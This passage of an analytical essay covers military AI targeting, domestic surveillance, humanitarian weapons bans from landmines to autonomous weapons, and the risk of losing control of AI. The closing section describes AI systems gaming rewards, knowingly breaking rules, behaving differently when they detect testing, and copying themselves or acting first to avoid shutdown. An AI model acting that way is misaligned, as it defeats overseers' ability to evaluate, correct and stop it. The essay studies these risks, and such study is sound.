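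Even so, the haste and the shortage of people to check the targets probably both mattered. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 per cent in recent years, and the one at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on these teams reviewed the school before the missiles were launched. Palantir has since added a feature that searches the intelligence for reasons to reject a target, and it has reportedly caught some errors. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

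### Fewer deaths per strike, or more strikes

The case for precision is based on a real improvement in weapons. British bombers in 1941 usually missed their targets by miles, but a guided missile can hit one building. AI could also help an army notice children in a courtyard, find a hospital missing from its maps or choose a smaller bomb. But a precise missile still hits whichever building planners choose, as the missiles at Minab did.

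AI can reduce the average number of civilians killed per strike and still increase total civilian deaths if it leads to more strikes. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes that kill 400 civilians. If AI halves the deaths per strike but helps the army find enough targets for 3,000 strikes, 600 civilians will die.

Faster bombing did not shorten the war in Iran, although supporters can argue that it may end a war sooner. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that few targets were left on the list, but the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. A realist could make the same criticism, since Washington had used up its missiles without getting what it wanted.

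Critics also say that AI lowers the threshold for using force, because a government that expects a quick and easy victory will go to war more readily. This is plausible but hard to show, because governments can expect quick victories without AI, as European governments did in 1914.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried to test the precision claim in Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's early algorithms in December 2017. She found no evidence that the algorithms reduced civilian harm, which rose after their introduction. But President Trump had reportedly loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017 (The Intercept, 2019), which alone could explain a rise. The number of civilian deaths is also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the American military has confirmed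 five.

Shabibi also describes how, during the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven picked out a nearby vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the commander ordered an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The American military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly found a vehicle but could not show who was in it.

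### The records that would settle it

To decide between the two claims, researchers would need a record of every target that people or software proposed, including those that reviewers rejected. Rejections matter because a reviewer who never rejects a target is probably not checking them carefully. For each target, the record would have to show the evidence, the time spent on review and what investigators later found at the site. Researchers would also need to compare strikes made with and without AI under the same rules. An army could make this possible by giving a new system to some units a few months before others.

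Researchers would also need data on many strikes to tell whether AI changes how often civilians are killed. Suppose 2 per cent of strikes kill civilians without AI and 1 per cent do with it. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes with AI and 2,300 without. The United States has declared only 302 actions in Somalia since 2007. It made about 13,500 strikes in Iran, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes that Maven supported almost all of them, which leaves hardly any strikes without it for comparison.

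Armies also have to investigate what they hit. Egypt Independent reported that American analysts almost always begin a full review of the evidence immediately after a notable strike, but that nobody had ordered one for Minab by early July. Investigators in a separate inquiry had interviewed people involved in the strike.

On current evidence, AI clearly helps armies find more targets. Nobody has shown that it reduces civilian deaths or measured how many additional deaths it causes.

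### Surveillance at home

Governments can use much the same method on their own people. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, used a platform that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to list people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's police app in 2019 and found that it flagged lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door. According to Chinese documents that journalists published later that year, the platform listed 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges. China's government called the documents fake.

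Thousands of people lost their freedom within days, on evidence that they could not see or challenge. No missile strikes followed these scores, so a count of war deaths would leave out this harm. UNDP's definition of human security covers it because the definition includes safety from repression.

### Hurried adoption

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and some AI-safety groups use the idea of an arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards. It contrasts this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and then on nuclear power. Starr proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. Governments have not agreed on a comparable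 limit for AI.

The nuclear age is a mixed precedent, because governments also spread fallout over people who had no say. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. But for a family living next to a possible target, how AI compares with human analysts seems to matter a great deal. The researchers' objection is still a good warning about scale, because a fault in a shared program may recur in every strike it supports, while different analysts tend to make different mistakes.

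Urgency has already weakened oversight of weapons testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing by about half, having called it redundant. A mistake can also endanger far more people than those at the target. Torpey reports that a chatbot used by an American special operations analyst falsely indicated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts, and that American forces nearly boarded it. Boarding the ship could have led to a clash between two nuclear powers.

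### Smaller wars as proving grounds

Armies learn most about new weapons by using them, and great powers often do this in other countries. Maven's developers trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, whose people had no more say in this than the Marshall Islanders had in nuclear testing. Shabibi writes that one developer described the campaign in Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

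In 2025, Ukraine's government invited foreign companies to test new weapons at the front, hoping to get better ones for its own defence. Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk if a test goes wrong, but their own government judged that they would gain from the testing.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI, because they show rivals what works and help it spread. It describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchanging military knowledge. Rivals have many wars to learn from, since 2024 had 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. A government losing a small war may also use software that it would otherwise have tested for longer, though Kempkey and colleagues call this part of their argument speculative.

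Some of what people learn in these wars reaches criminals. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and reports suggest that cartel members later joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly drones. Kempkey and colleagues note that so far such people have brought back human skills, not AI.

### Uses that protect people

The same techniques can find mines. In 2020 Jasper Baur and colleagues trained software to recognise small plastic mines in drone photographs. It was right 99.3 per cent of the time on ground that partly overlapped with its training images, but only 71.5 per cent on ground that was new to it. Clearance teams can use this kind of software to decide where to start, which saves time when a country has thousands of square kilometres to search, but farmers cannot safely rely on it to know that a field is clear.

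In Syria, the company Hala Systems combined plane-spotters' reports with sensor data to predict where aircraft would strike, and sent people warnings a few minutes ahead, which is enough time to reach a cellar. By Hala's own estimate, this cut casualties by 20 to 30 per cent in heavily bombed areas.

Forecasts of atrocities give governments more time but are much less exact. The Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum helps run, ranks countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing. About two-thirds of new mass killings have begun in countries in its top thirty. Only one or two begin in a typical year, so most of those thirty countries will not have one.

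Even a precise warning helps only if somebody acts on it. For more than a year, researchers at Yale used satellite images to warn about the danger to civilians in El Fasher, a besieged city in Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, captured the city in October 2025 and killed large numbers of civilians. As in Rwanda, other countries did not send the protection that the people in danger needed.

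### Which harms come from competition

An account of the Iran war that covered only states would record some 13,500 strikes, a damaged enemy and no decisive result. It might mention the school as an embarrassment that strengthened Iran's case at the United Nations. An account focused on people would record who died and why nobody checked. The same approach also covers people in Ukrainian villages who are afraid to walk to a shop, and prisoners in Xinjiang whom no foreign army threatened.

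Competition between states probably did not cause some of these harms, and listing them does not establish that it caused the others. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after local unrest, and that the technology helped suppress later unrest. Fear of their own citizens seems to explain these purchases better than fear of the United States does. Russian pilots who hunt cyclists are fighting a war of conquest, and would presumably be fighting it even if Washington and Beijing were not competing over AI.

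The link is clearer for hurried adoption, because Hegseth gave the race as his reason for accepting more risk. It is also fairly clear for Maven's origins, because the 2017 memo that created the project said the Pentagon needed AI to "maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The Pentagon first used Maven's algorithms on people in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, none of which was competing with the United States in AI.

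In the Minab case, competition helps explain why American forces had Maven and were in a hurry to use it, but not why a database still listed the school as a military building about ten years after the fence went up. Having nine more people at Central Command check for civilians might have corrected that entry, whereas a truce with China would not have.

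## Weapons bans made to protect civilians, from landmines to autonomous weapons

Most arms-control treaties, such as the 1972 treaty on missile defences, are bargains between rivals. *Humanitarian disarmament* means banning or limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people, whatever their effect on the balance of power, so a country may sign even if its most dangerous neighbour refuses. Campaigners and sympathetic governments have produced treaties of this kind on landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). Many of the same people now want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

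### How campaigners got landmines banned

An antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or catches a tripwire, sometimes decades after the soldiers who laid it have left. In the 1980s surgeons and aid workers in Cambodia, Afghanistan and elsewhere treated large numbers of farmers and children who had lost legs. They collected figures on the injuries, and in 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

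Campaigners also questioned whether armies needed the mines. A 1996 International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of 26 conflicts found that antipersonnel mines had rarely if ever decided the outcome. That year, fifteen retired American commanders told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. One of them was Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War.

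Governments were already discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block a proposal, and their talks had produced only modest limits. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada bypassed this process. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, its foreign minister, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban.

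The governments that wanted a ban then negotiated it outside the CCW, working closely with the campaigners. At the final talks in Oslo, delegates could settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote, whereas under the CCW's rules a single country could have held up the treaty. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay, failed to persuade the others, and stayed out.

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Its members promise never to use, make, store or trade antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and those able to help survivors must do so.

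The campaigners knew that some of the largest military powers would not join the ban, and China, Russia and the United States never have. They hoped to make landmines so disreputable that even these countries would hesitate to use them. Global Rift reports that the major holdouts largely avoided them for years, though Russia laid many in Chechnya. Stigma may explain only part of this restraint, because the United States fought few battles in which mines would have helped.

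The effect on members is clearer. Global Rift reports, citing the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, the campaign's yearly report, that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and that 32 have cleared every known minefield. But compliance is imperfect. Landmine Monitor (2025) notes that Greece and Ukraine still held mines they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010 respectively. It also lists twelve countries outside the treaty as mine producers, of which India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines.

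Mines and other explosives left over from wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearing charity MAG, adds that 84 per cent of them were civilians. Half of the civilians were children, according to *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express. Myanmar (1,891 casualties) and Syria (1,602), neither of which belongs to the mine ban treaty, together accounted for half of the total.

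The total was 650 higher than in 2024. Syria accounted for 587 of the increase, because families were returning to mined towns and fields after the fall of the Assad government. The figures are good evidence that mines remain dangerous after wars end, but much weaker evidence about the treaty, since they also include unexploded shells and home-made mines laid by armed groups that never signed it.

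### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act much like landmines. Israel fired several million of these small bombs into southern Lebanon in 2006, most in the last days of the war, and the UN estimated that up to a million had not exploded. When the parties to the CCW could not agree to negotiate a ban that November, Norway started separate talks, which produced a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

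The negotiators of the Convention on Cluster Munitions defined the banned weapon partly by the harm it was likely to do. The treaty still allows a shell with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy, can detect a single target, and has devices to destroy or disable itself. This exception let some armies keep modern anti-tank shells, and probably made it easier for them to give up the rest. By the end of 2023, members had destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions.

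The stigma against cluster munitions also had some effect in countries outside the treaty. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, citing the political climate as well as falling orders. But Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023, when Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the treaty, which left 111 members.

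The campaign for a nuclear ban used the same method with much less success. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, and in 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty by 122 votes to one. The treaty bans possessing or using nuclear weapons and requires members to help people harmed by their use or testing. More than 70 countries have joined, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has.

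Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. No government appears to have cut its arsenal because of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the number of warheads available for use has kept rising. Supporters answer that stigma takes decades to work. That may be true, but they could give the same answer however long the treaty failed to reduce arsenals.

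### The realist explanation

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that governments can agree on arms control only when they do not much need it, because the rivalries that make weapons dangerous also prevent agreement. His argument implies that a humanitarian ban will hold where the weapon matters little to strong states or where the states that joined the ban face no serious threat, and that it is likely to weaken if those states come under greater threat.

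Treaty membership fits well with the realist view that states keep the weapons they think they need. Nuclear weapons matter most to the countries that have them, and none of those countries has given them up under the 2017 treaty banning them. The countries outside the mine treaty include India, Pakistan and both Koreas, which all have hostile borders to guard. Finland and Poland, which border Russia, did not become full members until 2012, after most of Europe.

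Greece and Turkey, which had come close to war in 1996, joined the mine treaty together in 2003. Each could see that the other was giving up the same weapon. A defensive realist could easily explain this, but it is more cooperation than one would expect from Gray's argument.

Even if Gray was right, the mine treaty may have done a great deal of good, because a weapon with almost no military value can still ruin civilians' lives. If governments gave up 55 million mines because they hardly needed them, the people who would have stepped on some of those mines benefited just as much.

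### Why Russia's neighbours left

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty, saying the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The Finnish government said it still supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but had to reassess its defence needs, according to Counter-IED Report, a site that reposts news about explosives. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, wants to be able to mine the border within 48 hours of a threat.

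Mines can slow an invader while reserves mobilise and allies arrive, which matters a great deal to a country as small as Estonia. The war in Ukraine also cast doubt on the ICRC's 1996 conclusion that antipersonnel mines have limited military value. Dense Russian minefields, covered by artillery and helicopters, helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. Most of the vehicles lost there hit anti-tank mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty allows, but antipersonnel mines make it much harder for soldiers on foot to clear a path.

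Jervis's theory partly supports the five governments. A mine in Finnish soil cannot harm anyone in Russia, so it comes close to the purely defensive weapon that a peaceful state should prefer. By this reasoning, it is odd to ban mines and allow bombers. But Russia has used mines to hold land it seized, so mines also help aggressors.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal cannot take effect while the withdrawing country is at war. Instead, its government announced in 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty, arguing that Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor an unfair advantage. Landmine Monitor calls the suspension unlawful and reports growing signs that Ukraine has used antipersonnel mines. The drafters evidently meant the rule to bind governments when they were most tempted to break it, but Ukraine's decision shows that such a rule can do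 little to restrain a government that believes its survival is at stake.

Campaigners reply that a mine laid in self-defence is just as dangerous to the people who live nearby. Mark Hiznay, who edits Landmine Monitor's work on ban policy, warned in its 2025 press release that clearance can take decades and that new victims will need help long after the fighting ends. In *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Human Rights Watch, where he also works, urged governments to condemn the withdrawals. Campaigners also fear that each withdrawal makes the next one easier, including for governments with weaker reasons for leaving.

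The slow pace of clearance supports the case for banning landmines. About 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine may contain mines or other explosives, according to Ukrainian government figures in Global Rift. Teams around the world cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). At that rate, clearing an area as large as the suspected land in Ukraine would take about 800 years. Surveys usually show that most suspected land is safe, so the real task is much smaller, but farmers cannot use the land until somebody has checked it.

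A human-security analyst may sometimes disagree with the campaigners. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country mines its border in a crisis, that the mines later kill 300 of its civilians, and that an occupation would kill 20,000. The mines would save lives on average if they reduced the chance of occupation by more than 1.5 percentage points. It is hard to know how much antipersonnel mines add to the anti-tank mines, artillery and drones that the treaty allows, and none of the five governments has published an estimate that outsiders can check. Poland's plan to keep its mines in storage would limit the harm in peacetime, but soldiers who lay mines in a hurry are less likely to map them properly.

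Realism predicted the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty well. Of the seven members that share a land border with Russia and are not its allies, five have left, Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, and only Norway remains a full member. No other country has left. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since the start of 2025, and the Mines Advisory Group (MAG) puts membership at 162.

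Campaigners believed that stigma would restrain countries in wartime, whether or not they had signed the Mine Ban Treaty. It did not restrain Russia or Myanmar, and in late 2024 the United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine despite having stopped exports in 1992. Norway's decision to stay in the treaty gives the campaigners' view some support. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in 2025 that leaving would weaken the stigma and make it easier for others to use mines. But Norway had less to lose by staying, because its border with Russia is short and far from its main cities.

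### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

A mine is a crude autonomous weapon, since nobody decides whom it will kill. In 2013 several of the groups that had worked against mines helped to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and in 2014 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing weapons that select their own targets. An expert group has met on the subject since 2017. Governments endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019, but in 2021 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

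Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly voted 152 to 4 in December 2023 to call for action on autonomous weapons, and 166 to 3 a year later to hold further consultations. In November 2025 one of its committees backed another resolution by 156 to 5, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it. These resolutions put pressure on governments but do not bind them.

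The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Most countries there supported negotiating a binding agreement, known as a protocol, by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement.

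The proposal shrank during the week. The drafts in the table come from Løvold's (2026) account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| When | What the draft asked governments to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions" |
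| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia had already blocked the agenda on the first day. Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given him no authority to accept any "negotiations". The final text therefore omits that word and any mention of prohibitions. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

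The result was a small step, though the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". Since 2023 the group's task had been to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it has to write the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States can block the text, or let it through and still block it from becoming law. Løvold concludes that countries that want binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere.

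### What each side wants

The Russian government says existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In 2024 it argued that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states, and that they should stay within the CCW, where it has a veto.

The United States prefers voluntary rules. In 2023 it launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty countries endorsed. Voluntary rules are quicker to agree on and easier to revise as the technology changes. But a government can easily drop them when it is in a hurry, as the Pentagon is now.

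Campaigners argue that the laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians but do not specify how much control a human must have over a machine that makes this distinction. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others with human supervision and limits on their targets and on where and for how long they operate. Many warships already have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly, and the proposal could leave these largely unaffected.

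China has said it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but only on those that meet a list of conditions, including that nobody can stop them once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing under this ban.

### Why mines were easier to ban

Scharre reviewed past weapons bans in *Army of None* (2018) and thought they were most likely to succeed when the weapon seemed horrible and had little military value, few countries had to cooperate, and the rule was simple. Britain undermined the rule against bombers in the 1930s because it wanted to keep bombing parts of its empire. The table compares antipersonnel mines in 1997 with autonomous weapons now.

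| | Antipersonnel mines in 1997 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Thousands of known victims every year | Few confirmed cases |
| Military value | Useful, but seldom decisive | Already useful and probably rising |
| Where the line falls | Whether a person's step or touch sets it off | How much a human controls each attack |
| Evidence of a violation | The mine itself | Software, which may not survive the attack |
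| Civilian uses | None | The same software guides civilian drones |

Autonomous weapons differ from landmines most in their military value. A drone that finds its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its signal, and one person could launch hundreds of them. Governments do have substitutes, such as the thin optical cables that Russian and Ukrainian pilots now use to steer some drones. Nobody can jam the cable, and a human stays in control, but the cable limits the drone's range and each drone still needs a pilot.

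Autonomous weapons are hard to separate from human-controlled ones because the two can share software. A drone that follows a target its pilot has marked may need only a software update to choose its own targets. Members of the mine treaty could destroy their stockpiles, but a government that deleted a targeting program could keep a copy or write another.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare checking limits on autonomous weapons with nuclear inspections. A 1987 treaty made the Soviet Union give up its SS-20 missile but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can measure what a program will do in battle. Private companies also improve AI faster than diplomats usually negotiate.

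The mine treaty depends on members' own reports, campaigners who check them, and the mines that people find, and has never relied on routine inspections. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies provide similar evidence for drones by keeping a sealed record of every attack and depositing a digital fingerprint of the record. Investigators could later ask for the record of a suspicious strike and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it. An army could still fail to record an attack, though a missing record would be suspicious.

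The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a more hopeful precedent. CCW members adopted it by consensus before any army had used the weapons widely, so a ban does not always need thousands of victims first. Lasers were common in civilian life and in military rangefinders, so the negotiators banned only those designed to blind people permanently. Realists can point out that armies lost little, since they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier.

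A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would resemble the ban on blinding lasers more than a general ban on autonomous weapons would. Armies could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and missiles, where a computer is less likely to mistake a civilian for a target. The narrower ban would not protect the driver of a civilian truck that software mistook for a military one. The Russian and Ukrainian armies would probably refuse it, because infantry are now among the main targets of drones in Ukraine.

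Governments could agree on such a ban outside the CCW, as they did for landmines. If the earlier treaties are a guide, Russia and the United States would stay out, and so would many countries that fear an attack. The ban would be more likely to influence arms manufacturers, banks, and governments that have not yet bought these weapons and have no urgent reason to.

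## Loss of control of AI as a threat to states and people alike

Rendall and colleagues warn that, besides the risks of losing the race or provoking a war, haste to build superintelligence could produce an AI that nobody controls, which would threaten the winner as much as the loser. They think the first country to build superintelligence might not be able to decide when to use it, whereas the country that built the first atomic bombs could. If they are right, a realist who cares only about the survival of the state has as much reason to prevent loss of control as an analyst who cares only about people.

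### What has to be true

The argument depends on four claims: that people can build AI far more capable than themselves, that it may pursue goals nobody intended, that people may be unable to stop it, and that racing makes these failures more likely.

It is easier to believe that people can build superintelligence now that AI does much of the programming behind new AI. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates of the date have since become much earlier. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas take time to get through factories and procurement offices. Those delays would slow AI's effects on the economy, but they would be less of an obstacle to an AI that did its damage through computers.

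Fearon, in his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. He would rather start with what superintelligence could not do, such as travel faster than light or predict a general's private coin toss. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is now a real danger.

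The reply is sound, but it treats Fearon as dismissing a danger he did not assess. He wrote that he had no considered views on AI systems that threaten security on their own, and he worried more about AI helping small groups make biological weapons. His doubt is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, but not to think the probability is low. The danger may not require anything unimaginable, since a program no better than a skilled human hacker could do great harm if millions of copies were running.

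The claim about unintended goals has the most direct evidence. Developers train AI by rewarding it for results, and capable systems often earn the reward in ways the developers did not want. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI already knowingly breaks rules for reward. The most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them, and they sometimes behave differently as a result, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

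Even a very intelligent AI might not discover the right values and follow them, though some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent one would. Philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would all reach the same moral conclusions, and an AI might recognise a moral truth without acting on it.

An AI with harmless-sounding goals could still be dangerous, because power, resources and survival help with almost any goal. Waltz made a similar argument about states, which must survive to pursue anything else. The comparison is imperfect because nobody designs a state, while developers can try to train an AI to accept being switched off. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to want AI that increases their own power, which would work against such training. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large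 existential risk or that it poses none.

People might not be able to shut down a superintelligence, because it could copy itself to other computers, steal secrets to bargain with, or persuade someone to leave it running. The chance to stop it would therefore come earlier, while people were still more capable than the AI. Experts disagree about whether developers would notice the problem in time. Rendall and colleagues add that people and AI could then face a security dilemma of their own. People might hurry to shut down a system they feared, and a system that predicted this might act first.

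Racing makes this worse by taking time and staff away from safety research, encouraging secrecy, and making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Miles Brundage, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, says that AI companies already cut corners to keep up with one another. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one would go ahead.

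How much racing matters depends on how hard it is to align AI with human intentions. If alignment is easy, even hurried developers will probably manage it. If it is impossible, a slower race only postpones the disaster, unless people use the time to decide not to build superintelligence. Racing does the most harm if alignment is possible but takes several years of careful work, and nobody yet knows whether that is the case.

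Unlike with most military dangers, a state gains when its rival gets better at preventing loss of control of AI. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share AI safety research in the same way, even if they can agree on nothing else. A realist might object that methods that make AI follow instructions reliably also make AI a better weapon. Governments would have to choose carefully what to share, as they did with the locks.

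### The safety race as a model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, several developers compete in the model, and each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A developer's score is its capability minus its chosen level of safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each developer minds a rival's safe victory. At 0, a developer is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

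If the developers know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 1, it chooses safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, it can choose safety of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, it can be completely safe, because the runner-up no longer gains enough from winning to take the risk.

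Armstrong and his co-authors also found that developers may take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. This complicates Kreps's case for openness. Published test results might stop two governments from misjudging each other in a crisis, but they would also show a developer with a small lead how much safety it had to give up to stay ahead.

The model assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. This is reasonable for a company whose worst possible outcome is bankruptcy, but strange when the disaster is human extinction.

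### When racing stops being the best choice

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption. In their model, two states each choose either to race or to pause for safety. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*. The chance of this is 15 per cent if the winner raced, a figure loosely based on surveys of experts, and zero if it paused.

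The odds of winning depend on any lead one state already has and on how uncertain the technology is. If two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), each wins half the time when both make the same choice, but a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. If *C* is 3, the racing state's average payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. The table gives a state's average payoff in each situation.

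| Outcome | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both states race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* attributes this view to people who favour racing, and rejects it. When *C* is 3, a state does better by doing the same as its rival, as in the Stag Hunt, and should pause if it is at least 48 per cent sure that its rival will. When *C* is 10, a state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does.

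The game changes from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt when *C* passes about 1.6, and racing is no longer worthwhile at all once *C* reaches about 8.9. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. A believable promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore make a pause easier to agree on.

A clear leader has more reason to pause than a laggard. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. If *C* is 2, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard should race, since racing is its only good chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It supports Aschenbrenner's idea that a leader has time to work on safety, but it also shows that the leader's restraint may not be enough.

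The result depends heavily on the assumed 15 per cent risk of losing control through racing. If officials accepted the same odds of winning but put that risk at only 1 per cent, *C* would have to be about 38, instead of 1.6, before a state preferred to join its rival in pausing. Someone who expects human extinction might choose a value far above 38, but an official who expects a damaging accident would not. Two governments may also choose different values, while the model uses the same one for both. The model leaves out how each government would check that the other had paused.

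Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite open letters by scientists, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from AI. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The evidence shows that concern spread, but not that the governments leading in AI now think a pause is in their interest.

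### Why companies go faster than they would together

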